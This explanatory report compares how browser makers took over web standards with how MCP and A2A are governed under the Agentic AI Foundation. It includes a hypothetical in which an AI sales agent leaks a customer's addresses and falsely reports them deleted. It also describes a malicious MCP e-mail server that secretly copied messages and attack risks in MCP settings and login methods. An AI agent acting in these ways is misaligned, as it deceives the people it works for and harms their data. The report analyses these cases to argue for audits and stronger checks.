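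Freed's submission for the proposed change to the DOM Standard also includes WHATWG's usual checklist, which requires two interested implementers and none opposed. A single browser maker can therefore block the removal of a feature as well as its addition, a power that nobody outside the browser makers has.

Chrome switched XSLT off in version 158 on 17 November 2026, as the Japanese site 窓の杜 reported in *「Google Chrome 158」が公開* (2026). Freed had proposed that date a year earlier. Websites and companies that ask for more time can keep XSLT until 17 August 2027. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge Retires Native XSLT* (2026), Microsoft planned to switch it off in Edge in December and remove the last override the following summer.

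Apple and Mozilla have also said they intend to drop XSLT, but they have moved more slowly. In October 2025 van Kesteren proposed that WebKit start warning developers who use it (*Warn for XSLT usage*). Chrome stopped supporting XSLT while the DOM Standard was being edited to discourage its use. In August 2026 WHATWG's contributors were still discussing how to word a notice in the standard that XSLT is deprecated (van Kesteren 2026).

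Chrome's removal of XSLT has done little visible damage so far, though nobody has counted the abandoned pages that use it. Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026), an AI-written article, checked 36 sitemaps and found nine that now appear as raw code in Chrome. Search engines can still read them, and WordPress, which many websites run on, is dropping the stylesheets from its sitemaps.

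Browser makers had a reasonable case for removing XSLT. Archibald pointed out in *Making XML human-readable without XSLT* that it was used less than Flash and other features were when browsers dropped them. Repairing it took time away from features that far more people use. Removing an old feature also leaves a new engine such as Ladybird with less to build.

But the episode shows that backward compatibility depends on competition between browsers. Browser makers had a commercial reason to keep even scrolling text working, since a browser that broke old pages would lose users to one that didn't. That reason disappears when every browser maker drops a feature together, because users then can't switch to a browser that still supports it.

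### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Google had far more trouble removing third-party cookies. A cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser. A third-party cookie is set by a site other than the one the user is visiting, usually an advertising company's, and lets that company recognise the same person across many sites. In 2019 Google announced a plan to remove these cookies from Chrome and a set of replacements called the Privacy Sandbox, according to Clifford Chance's *The cookie doesn't crumble after all* (2025). With one replacement, Topics, the browser inferred a user's likely interests from recent browsing and shared a few of them with advertisers.

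Safari and Firefox were already blocking most third-party cookies. Google's plan to do the same in Chrome was more contentious because Google also sells advertising. Its rivals needed the cookies to follow people across the web, while Google could learn a great deal about them from its own services. In early 2021, after a complaint from the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began to investigate whether the change would give Google's advertising products an unfair advantage over independent companies.

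In February 2022 Google made legally binding commitments to settle the case. The commitments put the CMA in charge of "overseeing Google's design, development and ultimate implementation" of the plan (CMA, 2022). No W3C group or WHATWG contributor has had comparable authority over a browser maker's product.

Google repeatedly postponed removing third-party cookies. In 2024 it proposed to let users choose whether to keep them. The CMA was mostly satisfied with the replacement tools but had concerns about how users would be given that choice, according to AdExchanger's *The CMA wants updated Privacy Sandbox commitments from Google by next month*. In April 2025 Google dropped its plan for a separate prompt offering the choice and said it would keep third-party cookies (CMA timeline, *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*). The CMA released Google from its commitments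 that October. Google also dropped Topics and several other replacement tools, which had attracted little interest from the industry (AdExchanger, *Google pulls the plug on Topics, PAAPI and other major Privacy Sandbox APIs*).

Google could put Topics in Chrome without anyone's permission, but it could not make advertising companies use it. They had little reason to switch while the old cookies still worked. Removing the cookies would have given them a reason, but the CMA was supervising that step. The Privacy Sandbox failed even though the largest browser maker had built it, which differs from the failure Hickson described in 2009, where browser makers refuse to build a specification.

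The people who relied on XSLT had no such protection. They were scattered, most had little money at stake, and browser makers gained no obvious advantage over a competitor by removing XSLT, so a competition authority had no reason to intervene. Advertising companies, by contrast, had a large business to defend and a regulator whose job covered their complaint. James Rosewell, a co-founder of Movement for an Open Web, called the result "a victory for the Open Web" in MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*. The result was certainly a victory for Google's advertising rivals, but it left third-party cookies on by default for Chrome's users.

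## How standards for AI agents have been made since 2024

HTML already belonged to a formal standards body when browser makers set up their own group, whereas the main protocols for AI agents began at individual companies. Anthropic wrote MCP and Google wrote A2A, and each company later gave its protocol to a foundation that its competitors also belong to. Several formal standards bodies now also have work on agents under way.

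### What MCP and A2A do

Suppose ten AI applications need fifty tools, such as calendars, databases and search engines. Without a common protocol, developers may have to write a separate connector for each pair, or 500 in all. With MCP, each application and each tool has to implement the protocol only once, for a total of 60 implementations. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP as a response to this problem, which earlier plug-in systems handled poorly.

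A program that offers tools through MCP is called a server. It can run on the user's own computer or somewhere else on the internet. A simple exchange goes like this:

1. The application asks the server what tools it has. The server returns a list that gives each tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts.
2. The application passes the list to its AI model. When the user asks about otters, the model chooses the server's `search` tool.
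3. The application sends the server a request to run the tool.
4. The server runs the search and returns the results. The application gives them to the model, which uses them in its answer.

The main part of the request in step 3 looks like this, in an example adapted from Model Context Protocol (2026):

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search",
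    "arguments": { "q": "otters" }
  }
}
```

The server puts the same `id` in its reply so the application can match the reply to the request. If the tool needs something from the user first, the server requests it instead of returning a result, and the application repeats the original request with the user's answer attached. The database company Supabase wants to use this to check with users before a query deletes their data.

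MCP does not determine whether an agent should use a tool. As Xiong and colleagues point out, an agent can learn from a tool's description how to use it, but not whether a particular use is authorised or safe. The companies that run agents have to add their own checks.

A2A lets one agent hand work to another. Each agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, and receives progress reports and then the finished work. The agent doing the work does not have to reveal its prompts, tools or plans. This suits companies that want to cooperate without showing one another how their agents work, but it also makes it harder to find out what went wrong and who is liable.

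Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant built into its phones, to the agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Tencent is connecting WeChat to phone assistants in the same way, so a user can ask the assistant to start a WeChat video call.

### From single companies to a shared foundation

Anthropic released MCP as open-source software on 25 November 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). Four months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company would support it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) described this as notable because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded start-up rival. OpenAI first added MCP to its toolkit for building agents and planned to add it to ChatGPT's desktop program. A company offering a tool could then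 write one MCP server and expect it to work with both Anthropic's and OpenAI's products.

IBM released the Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025, and Google launched a competing protocol, A2A, a month later. In June, Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects (Linux Foundation, 2025). IBM merged its protocol into A2A in August, and A2A's first stable version followed in March 2026.

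On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the AAIF, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cloudflare and Bloomberg. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a software project, and Block contributed goose, a program for running agents.

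The gift moved MCP to AAIF but left the same maintainers in charge of its design (Model Context Protocol, 2025). AAIF's board would control the budget, recruit members and approve new projects, while MCP and the other projects kept "full autonomy over their technical direction".

A2A moved into AAIF on 17 August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the protocol had been in the Linux Foundation's general portfolio, so Google had given up sole control more than a year earlier. AAIF argued that A2A's supporters included direct competitors, who would keep working together only if none of them controlled the protocol.

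### The July 2026 specification

MCP's maintainers published a new version of the specification on 28 July 2026 that changed how applications and servers start communicating. Previously, they first exchanged messages to agree on a version and a set of features, and the server could then open a session with an ID that the application had to repeat in every later request.

This worked well for one application and one server on the same computer. But a large online service runs on many computers, and a later request could fail by reaching one that did not recognise the session, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains. To avoid this, the service had to send each user back to the same computer or share session records among all its computers. In the new version, every request carries the information the server needs, so any computer can answer it.

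Developers whose programs relied on sessions had to rewrite those programs. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) reports that MCP previously had no formal policy on removing features. The maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice. The companies that run large services had the most to gain from the change and helped write the new version. AWS, for example, contributed an extension for long-running tasks.

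The maintainers have found it harder to remove an insecure way of logging in. In March 2025 they added an optional method for applications to register themselves with a server. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) cites a study that tested public servers with login systems and found a flaw in this method in 96.6 per cent of them. The maintainers moved to a safer method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback because existing software depended on it. According to the July specification, a future version will remove the old method, which still works for now.

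### How widely developers use the protocols

Most published figures count downloads of MCP's software development kits, which programmers use to add MCP to their software. The maintainers and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gave slightly different totals on the same day.

| Date | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over 97 million MCP downloads a month | Model Context Protocol |
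| December 2025 | 10,000 active MCP servers | Model Context Protocol |
| February 2026 | Over 70,000 potential MCP servers | Stein, cited by Bucknall and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Over 400 million MCP downloads a month | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Close to 500 million MCP downloads a month | Model Context Protocol |
| August 2026 | Over 150 organisations backing A2A | Agentic AI Foundation |

Downloads rose at least fourfold in under eight months, but they are a poor measure of users because automated systems often download the same kit each time they rebuild a program. The two server counts differ sevenfold, but they can't be used to measure growth because one covers active servers and the other potential ones. Even so, MCP spread quickly. Bucknall and colleagues note that the internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers.

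A2A's figure is even harder to interpret, because an organisation can back a protocol without using it much. AAIF gives examples of A2A in use but no count of the tasks agents exchange.

### Who governs AAIF

Companies join the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) at different levels. Each "platinum" member appoints one person to the Governing Board, the "gold" members together elect one more, and "silver" and "associate" members have no seat. AAIF's charter allows no more than eight platinum members, and the same eight have filled those places since the launch: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. AAIF lists platinum membership as "Not Available".

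At list prices, the gold members together pay more than the eight platinum members, but they share one seat while the platinum members have eight. Eighteen companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and ServiceNow, joined as gold members in February 2026, along with 79 silver members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Gold membership costs at least 200,000 dollars, so those 18 companies pay at least 3.6 million dollars in total. The platinum members pay 350,000 or 370,000 dollars each, which comes to at most about 3 million.

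Bucknall and colleagues compared AAIF with two other Linux Foundation funds: the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which houses software for running online services, and the PyTorch Foundation, which houses a widely used machine-learning toolkit. The table applies each fund's rules to the 18 gold and 79 silver members that joined AAIF in February.

| Fund whose rules apply | Seats for 18 gold members | Seats for 79 silver members |
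|---|---|---|
| AAIF | 1 | 0 |
| CNCF | 3 | 3 |
| PyTorch Foundation | 6 | 3 |

Neither of the other funds limits the number of platinum members. The CNCF also lists neutrality among its values and has a separate board for organisations that use its software but do not sell it. AAIF has no such stated value or board. David Nalley, who chairs AAIF's board, has nevertheless described the election of a gold representative as strengthening "inclusive, community-driven governance".

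AAIF's charter also sets a three-year start-up period, during which a platinum member that has contributed a project can veto changes to the charter, new rules, an increase in the number of platinum members and the admission of further projects. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies that hold this veto, and found nothing like it in the other two funds. If the three years run from the launch, the vetoes will expire in December 2028. Until then, Anthropic could keep a rival to MCP out of the foundation, but could not stop anyone from developing one elsewhere.

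A Technical Committee reviews proposals for new projects. Each platinum member has one representative on it, and other members have none. Anyone can attend its meetings and watch the recordings, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, but outsiders have no vote on the committee's decisions.

### Who governs MCP

Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have the final say on what goes into MCP, not AAIF's board. Six core maintainers direct the specification from day to day. Soria Parra, one of MCP's inventors, announced in April 2026 that Delimarsky was joining him as a lead maintainer and that Clare Liguori of AWS was becoming a core maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

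Someone who wants to change the Model Context Protocol (MCP) writes a formal proposal, and the core maintainers discuss and vote on such proposals every two weeks. MCP's governance rules let the lead maintainers appoint and remove core maintainers and veto any of their decisions. The project calls this arrangement "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a common open-source term for a founder who has the final say.

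Lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol hold the role for life. If one leaves, any remaining lead maintainers choose the successor. Bucknall and colleagues write that the community has no way to remove unpopular leaders. The project's contributor rules do allow it to take away a role for misconduct or prolonged inactivity, after a review. But they do not specify who would review a lead maintainer, and they give contributors no way to remove one whose decisions they dislike.

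Only the two lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules, so they can block any change by declining to propose it. They cannot make changes alone, because two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation company that formally holds the project must also approve.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project gives maintainer seats to individuals rather than companies. When it proposed this system, it said it wanted to prevent any one organisation from capturing the protocol. Maintainers who change jobs keep their seats, and the contributor rules require them to put the project's interests above their employer's. But when Bucknall and colleagues checked, every lead and core maintainer worked for one of AAIF's eight platinum members. A lead maintainer of MCP also chairs AAIF's Technical Committee, a core maintainer co-chairs it, and another core maintainer sits on both the committee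 and the board.

A security dispute in April 2026 shows what such authority can mean. When an MCP server runs on the user's computer, the application starts it with a command stored in a settings file. The firm OX Security warned that an attacker able to change this file could run any program on the computer. One proposed remedy was for applications to start only servers they had verified.

Anthropic replied that MCP relies on the settings file being trustworthy, and that the makers of applications are responsible for protecting it. Both points are now in MCP's security policy. There was also a practical argument for Anthropic's position, because the remedy would have stopped every existing server of this kind from starting until its author had published a description for applications to check. But four months after giving MCP to AAIF, Anthropic still answered for a weakness in the protocol,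 and OX Security could not appeal to anyone above MCP's own maintainers.

### The comparison with the IETF

Bucknall and colleagues also compared AAIF and MCP with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published HTML 2.0 and maintains most of the internet's basic protocols. The IETF has no members, and anyone can join a working group. The groups decide by rough consensus, which chairs sometimes judge by asking participants to hum.

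A committee of ten contributors fills most of the IETF's senior posts. The IETF draws the committee's members at random from contributors who qualify, for example by having attended three of the last five meetings. Most appointees serve two-year terms. Twenty qualified participants can petition to remove a leader. The IETF then forms another committee in the same way, which can dismiss the leader by a three-quarters majority.

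The IETF is less open in practice than these rules suggest. Companies pay employees to take part full-time, although participants officially speak only for themselves. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32 to 42 per cent of draft documents from 2010 to 2019. Other critics complain that a confrontational style keeps nonprofit organisations away. Bucknall and colleagues conclude only that the IETF's participants can hold their leaders to account in ways that MCP's participants cannot.

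Bucknall and colleagues say they do not want AAIF to copy the IETF, which some might consider too unusual to serve as a model. They argue that AAIF also compares poorly with its sister funds. Kubernetes, a CNCF project that manages software across many computers, has a seven-member steering committee elected by its contributors for two-year terms. PyTorch has a leader for life, as MCP does, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

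MCP's defenders could also argue that a fast-growing project needs a few people in charge to keep it coherent, and that those people can share power later. The July specification supports the first point. A small group replaced the way every MCP connection began, while the W3C's HTML group took seven years to turn an existing draft into a Recommendation. But nothing requires the lead maintainers to share power later. Bucknall and colleagues found only one arrangement with an end date, AAIF's start-up period.

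Bucknall and colleagues also consider the reply that unhappy contributors can fork MCP. Its licence allows this, as WHATWG's licence allowed the W3C to publish DOM 4.1. They doubt that a fork could compete, because so many companies already use MCP and the most likely backers of an alternative support MCP through AAIF. They add that people who have never contributed may also have an interest in how MCP is run, since its stewards expect it to become critical infrastructure.

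Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could favour their employers' products or refuse a feature that would help a competitor, though they do not accuse the leaders of abusing their position. They also acknowledge that concentrated power might make MCP safer, if the leaders used it to impose security measures that developers would otherwise put off.

### AAIF and WHATWG's Steering Group compared

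The table compares AAIF, and MCP where its own rules apply, with the group of browser-engine makers that has governed WHATWG since 2017.

| | AAIF and MCP | WHATWG's Steering Group |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Any company that pays for platinum membership, up to a limit of eight | An organisation that develops a major browser engine and distributes it widely |
| How members enter | All eight platinum places are taken; others can join at a lower level | Every existing member must agree |
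| Who can veto | Anthropic, Block or OpenAI, over AAIF's charter and new projects during the first three years; the lead maintainers, over MCP | Any one member, over new members and changes to the agreement; any two of the four, over other decisions |
| Who pays | Member companies, though approved nonprofit, academic and government bodies join free | The agreement sets no fee |
| Who may contribute | Anyone, but only established contributors can submit changes to MCP's specification text | Anyone who signs the contributor agreement |
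| How leaders are removed | MCP's lead maintainers serve for life, unless they lose the role for misconduct or inactivity | The other three companies can remove a member; the group can remove an editor |

To become an established contributor, a person normally needs two or three months of regular work on MCP and the support of two sponsors from different organisations. One core or lead maintainer can replace the two sponsors.

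The Steering Group's membership rules are stricter than AAIF's, since a company without a browser engine cannot buy a seat. Bloomberg and Block, which do not make leading AI models, have the same number of votes on AAIF's board as Anthropic and OpenAI. But AAIF's board has much less power over its protocols than the Steering Group has over HTML. The Steering Group can overrule an editor, whereas AAIF has promised to leave technical decisions to each project.

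MCP's lead maintainers are more like Hickson before 2017, except that WHATWG's invited members could in theory have replaced him. MCP's core maintainers cannot replace a lead maintainer over a disagreement, and the lead maintainers can dismiss them.

MCP and WHATWG also handle patents differently. MCP accepts contributions under the Apache 2.0 licence, which includes a free licence to any patents that cover the contributor's own work. Companies that don't contribute make no patent commitment under that licence. Participants in WHATWG's workstreams go further by also making patent commitments about its Review Drafts.

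### What the formal bodies are doing

The W3C hosts an AI Agent Protocol Community Group, which wants to develop protocols for agents to find, identify and work with one another across the web. The W3C's *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* lists agents' identities, descriptions of their abilities, and encryption among the group's subjects. This work overlaps considerably with A2A, whose agent cards already describe what an agent can do and can carry a signature to prove who issued them. A Community Group can publish specifications, but these are not W3C Recommendations, and the W3C's members have not endorsed them.

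Browser makers are working on agents through a different W3C group, the Web Machine Learning Community Group, where engineers from Google and Microsoft have proposed WebMCP. It would let a web page offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser. For example, an airline's page could offer a function that takes two cities and a date and returns a list of flights. The agent would then not have to work out which boxes to fill in and which buttons to press.

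WebMCP is separate from MCP, despite its name. It borrows MCP's idea of a tool with a name, a description and a list of inputs, but a script in the page does the work of an MCP server. Like other web features, it needs support from browsers. Google and Microsoft sit on WHATWG's Steering Group and on AAIF's board, yet they took this proposal to the W3C.

Engineers have also submitted drafts to the IETF on subjects such as how agents prove their identity and communicate. Anyone may submit a draft, which expires after six months unless its authors renew it. A draft has no official standing unless an IETF group adopts it, so the number of drafts is weak evidence of what the IETF will standardise.

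Governments have a formal role in some of the other bodies. Bucknall and colleagues report that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have started to develop standards for AI agents. ISO, the international standards body, has an AI committee whose work is relevant to agents, though its standards so far do not deal with them specifically.

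The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its stated aims are to help people adopt agents they can trust and to secure American dominance in the technology. So far, the initiative has supported a paper on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act, and a request for public comments on agent security. NIST is working with the companies that write agent protocols rather than designing a competing one.

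Bucknall and colleagues think this is sensible, and cite an earlier attempt by formal bodies to replace the internet's protocols. In the 1980s ISO and the ITU's predecessor developed a family of network standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). European governments and large companies such as IBM supported it. The committees tried to agree on complete specifications before anyone had built working software, and their compromises made the standards very complicated. By the early 1990s many of the committees were using TCP/IP, the protocols OSI was supposed to replace, to organise their own work by e-mail.

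OSI is a good warning against writing an agent standard without working software. It is a weaker argument for leaving the standard to a few companies, because TCP/IP came out of publicly funded research and the organisation that maintained it let anyone take part.

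## What carries over from browser makers to AI developers, and what does not

Few people have compared AI developers with the browser makers who took over HTML. Bucknall and colleagues come closest, but they compare MCP with the protocols underneath the internet, such as TCP/IP. Most lessons from WHATWG for AI agents are therefore inferences, and they hold only where AI developers are in a position like that of the browser makers. Five circumstances helped the browser makers:

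1. Only a few companies built browser engines.
2. Each company decided what went into its own browser, and people used the browser whether or not it followed a specification.
3. People wanted to keep visiting existing pages, which favoured extending HTML over replacing it.
4. Anyone could test a browser against the specification.
5. No law required browsers to follow the W3C's text.

### Who could refuse a developer-led protocol

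Few companies make the leading AI models, just as few make browser engines. But MCP needs software at both ends of a connection, and Bucknall and colleagues put the number of tools that support it at over 170,000. Like web page authors, most of the people who write these tools have too little influence to shape the specification. Many rely on MCP's official development kits, so their tools inherit the maintainers' decisions, including the weakness OX Security reported.

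But an MCP connection takes far less work to build than a browser engine. A company that disliked MCP could add a second protocol to its application without dropping the first. One company's refusal therefore does less damage than Apple's refusal to support Theora did, and a group of unhappy companies could leave more easily.

OpenAI and Anthropic are much like browser makers in that they decide what goes into ChatGPT and Claude, and consumers will use these products whatever the companies decide. But MCP runs in the software around a model, and many businesses write that software themselves. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may not supply that software at all. People who run such models have a good reason to use MCP, because so many tools already support it. They have much less reason to follow a rule that restricts what their agents do, and the model's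 developer cannot make them follow it.

Business customers such as banks and hospitals can also refuse to buy, so Hickson's "zero power" argument does not cover them. Large customers used this power on the web too. Bucknall and colleagues note that for years HTTPS, the encrypted way of fetching web pages, was mostly confined to uses such as payments, where the card industry required it. Customers of agent software are also starting to make demands. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*, panellists from Anthropic, Google and other companies described customers who insist on a full log of what an agent did. Many customers were still running trials, so they could easily stop using the software.

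Tool and content providers have power that page authors lacked. A page author in 2009 could hardly turn away everyone who used Safari. But in July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries over 16 per cent of internet traffic, began to block AI crawlers (programs that collect pages for AI companies) unless a site's owner allowed them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's crawler was then fetching 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back. The paper opposes blanket blocking and argues that an agent should have the same access as the person it works for. Still, Cloudflare could refuse crawlers on behalf of many small sites at once, and it sits on AAIF's board, so the developers of MCP and A2A cannot easily ignore it.

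Existing software is less of an obstacle to changing or replacing MCP than old pages were for HTML. Many old pages have no owner who could update them, but a server that people still use usually has someone who maintains it. That is partly why MCP's maintainers could remove sessions in July 2026, when WHATWG could not even remove a useless argument from `pushState()`. AI models can also adapt to changes that would break a script. If a provider renames a tool, a model can read the new description and still use the tool. MCP's maintainers can correct their mistakes more easily than WHATWG could, but a rival protocol could also replace MCP more easily than XHTML 2 could have replaced HTML.

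No government appears to require agents to use a particular protocol, so AI developers are as free as browser makers were to write their own. This could change where a government is a large customer. The United States required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016 and could set similar conditions for agents.

### Valid messages and broken promises

The comparison with browsers fails most clearly on public tests. A page author can check whether Firefox follows the HTML standard by opening a page and looking. Developers can test an agent's messages in much the same way. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A defines how agents send its messages over three established technologies. A program can check that each message has the right parts in the right form, but this check does not show whether agents keep the promises they make to each other.

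Suppose a café chain wants its AI purchasing agent to buy 200 chairs from a furniture maker, whose AI sales agent comes from a different developer.

1. The café's agent reads the sales agent's card, checks the signature and asks for a price that includes delivery.
2. The sales agent asks where the chairs should go. The café's agent sends the addresses of twelve cafés that the chain has not yet announced, on condition that the furniture maker uses them only for the quote and then deletes them.
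3. The sales agent accepts the condition. It works out the price and also passes the addresses to a partner that sells coffee machines.
4. The sales agent sends its answer. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
{
  "task": "chairs-17",
  "status": "completed",
  "pricePerChair": 84,
  "addressesDeleted": true
}
```

Every message in this exchange is valid. A checker can confirm that `addressesDeleted` contains either `true` or `false`, but it cannot check whether the furniture maker deleted anything, so a false answer passes. It would have rejected a message from an honest sales agent that wrote `"yes"` instead of `true`.

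A few weeks later, coffee-machine sellers start calling the chain. It has also given the addresses to builders, landlords and two other furniture makers, so it can't tell who leaked them. Even if it knew the sales agent was responsible, it couldn't tell whether the agent had followed an instruction to sell customers' data or had lost track of the condition, because A2A lets an agent keep its prompts and tools private.

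Suppose the furniture maker earns 500 dollars from the addresses and would lose 10,000 dollars of future orders if the café chain found out. If it cares only about money, it will keep its promise only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 500/10,000, or 5 per cent. A browser maker that broke a common feature of HTML would almost certainly be found out within days. Agents that make hidden promises need something that either makes discovery more likely or increases the loss from being caught. Audits and logs can do the first, and a reliable identity does the second because the café chain can then warn others about a particular company.

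MCP's designers have deliberately left most of this to others. According to Futurum Group's *MCP Dev Summit 2026*, Soria Parra said MCP was meant to connect AI applications to data, and that identity, monitoring and governance belonged to separate projects. This is a sensible way to keep a protocol simple, and WHATWG never tried to make websites honest either. But it means MCP's rapid spread is weak evidence that AI developers could agree on how agents should behave.

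The missing parts are hard to build. At the roundtable in Amsterdam, panellists repeatedly named identity as the biggest unresolved problem. Most access-control systems assume a human employee who waits for approval and then keeps broad access for a long time. Agents need narrow permissions that can be granted and withdrawn quickly. Bandara and colleagues list both MCP and A2A as having no "behavioral contracts", and propose that an agent declare its identity, the person it represents and its intentions each time it contacts a site. The site could use this information to set limits for different agents. It could check a signed identity, but it would have to take the declared intentions on trust.

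Something like the café example has already happened with MCP. Bucknall and colleagues cite an unofficial server that let agents send e-mail through a service called Postmark. It behaved properly for 15 versions, and then its author secretly added code that sent a copy of every message to an outside address. A test of its MCP messages would have found nothing wrong, because the server still sent the e-mails that agents asked it to send.

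Past behavior also predicts an agent's future behavior less reliably than a browser's. Developers update models often, so a protocol's weaknesses can change within months, as Bucknall and colleagues note. An agent that kept its commitments in a test last spring may now run on a different model.

### Do Not Track

The web once had a standard for behaviour of this kind. Do Not Track let people ask websites not to follow them from site to site. A user ticked a box, and the browser then added one short line to each request for a page, image or advertisement:

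```
DNT: 1
```

Every major browser maker added Do Not Track to its browser. The trade publication PPC Land dates its arrival in Internet Explorer and Firefox to March 2011, in Safari to July 2012 and in Chrome to November 2012. The W3C set up a working group to write the standard, with editors from Adobe and Apple. If the codec dispute is a guide, a feature that all the browser makers wanted and shipped should have survived.

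Do Not Track failed because browser makers controlled only whether the signal was sent. Honouring it was up to websites and advertising companies, many of which made money from tracking. The final text, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), states that "merely expressing a preference does not imply that all recipients will comply", and does not define what a site must do to comply. It lets a site reply with `N` for not tracking, `T` for tracking or `D` for disregarding the request, but almost no sites did.

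The working group never agreed on what tracking was. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade body, gave this as one of its reasons for walking out in September 2013. Microsoft had already undermined the signal by switching it on in the express setup for Internet Explorer 10, although the specification required it to be off until the user chose it. Roy Fielding, one of the specification's editors, responded by changing Apache, a widely used web server program, to ignore the signal from that browser. Apache's developers disabled his change a month later, but advertisers could now argue that the signal did not show what users wanted.

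The W3C closed its Do Not Track group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard. Apple removed the setting from Safari that March, partly because trackers can use an unusual setting to help recognise a browser. Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025, and its *Firefox Release Notes* direct users to the successor, Global Privacy Control.

Do Not Track's successor is also a one-line signal, but several American states require businesses to obey it. *Stronger Privacy for Californians*, from the advocacy group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, describes Do Not Track's failure as one of regulation, not of implementation. That explanation fits the browser makers' role, but it leaves out the dispute over definitions, which a law would also have had to settle.

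Legal force has had only a limited effect. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, checked 11,708 sites for the privacy codes that record whether a visitor has opted out. Only about a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share personal data had such a code. In April 2024, 45 per cent of that third (1,620 of 3,566) recorded the opt-out everywhere they should have, compared with 44 per cent in December 2023. Even these figures may overstate compliance, since a site could record the opt-out and still share the data, much as the furniture maker's agent wrote `true`.

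California has since fined companies. The health publisher Healthline paid 1.55 million dollars to settle a case over sharing visitors' data after they had sent the opt-out signal. Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025) explains that a further law will require browser makers to offer an easy-to-find opt-out setting from 1 January 2027. No legislature ever required browser makers to ship a feature of HTML.

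Browser makers had more success against tracking when they did not need anyone's cooperation. Safari and Firefox, for example, block most third-party cookies themselves. The café chain's agent could likewise send only the distance to each café, or wait until the furniture maker had signed a contract with a penalty. The comparison between Do Not Track and agents is an inference not found in these sources, but in both cases one company writes the signal and a different company has to honor it.

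### Working code and late security fixes

The best historical case for developer-led standards predates the web. In the 1970s an informal group of graduate students designed the first protocol for the ARPANET, the American military research network that preceded the internet. They designed it for a single uniform network, so it could not handle radio and satellite links, which had different delays and packet sizes. TCP/IP solved the problem. Its specifications appeared in September 1981, and the ARPANET permanently switched off the old protocol on 1 January 1983.

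When TCP/IP later beat OSI, the committee-designed alternative, the IETF's way of working also prevailed. Its engineers expected a proposal to come with working software, and they revised the text as people used it. David Clark, one of the internet's architects, said in 1992 that he and his colleagues believed in "rough consensus and running code". HTML5's defeat of XHTML 2 supports the same conclusion, though Bucknall and colleagues do not draw that comparison.

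Critics can cite the same history in reply, because TCP/IP won without being secure. Computers on the early internet could not verify a message's source address, so an attacker could pose as a trusted machine. In November 1988 a student's self-copying program disabled over 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. Engineers designed fixes for many such faults, but people were slow to adopt them.

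| Improvement | Standard published | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic | 2000 | In 2017 half of the most popular sites still did not use it by default |
| IPv6, a new addressing system | 1998 | About half of internet users in 2026 |
| DNSSEC, which protects the directory of website names | 2005 | Below 10 per cent in 2026 |

Bucknall and colleagues include IPv6, though it was not mainly a security measure, because it met the same obstacle. Someone who upgrades early pays the full cost and gets little benefit until others upgrade too. To use HTTPS, website owners had to buy a certificate and follow a complicated procedure. If they delayed, the people at risk from eavesdropping were mostly their visitors, who had no part in the decision.

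The developers' best reply also comes from the history of HTTPS. Adoption finally took off after a nonprofit project, Let's Encrypt, began giving certificates away and browser makers began warning users about unencrypted sites. A handful of companies could push millions of site owners to act because they controlled the browsers. MCP's maintainers could use their position in the same way. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the official kits could warn users when their agent is about to connect to an unverified server. They also suggest free scanning tools, and purchasing rules under which governments and large companies accept only certified servers for critical work.

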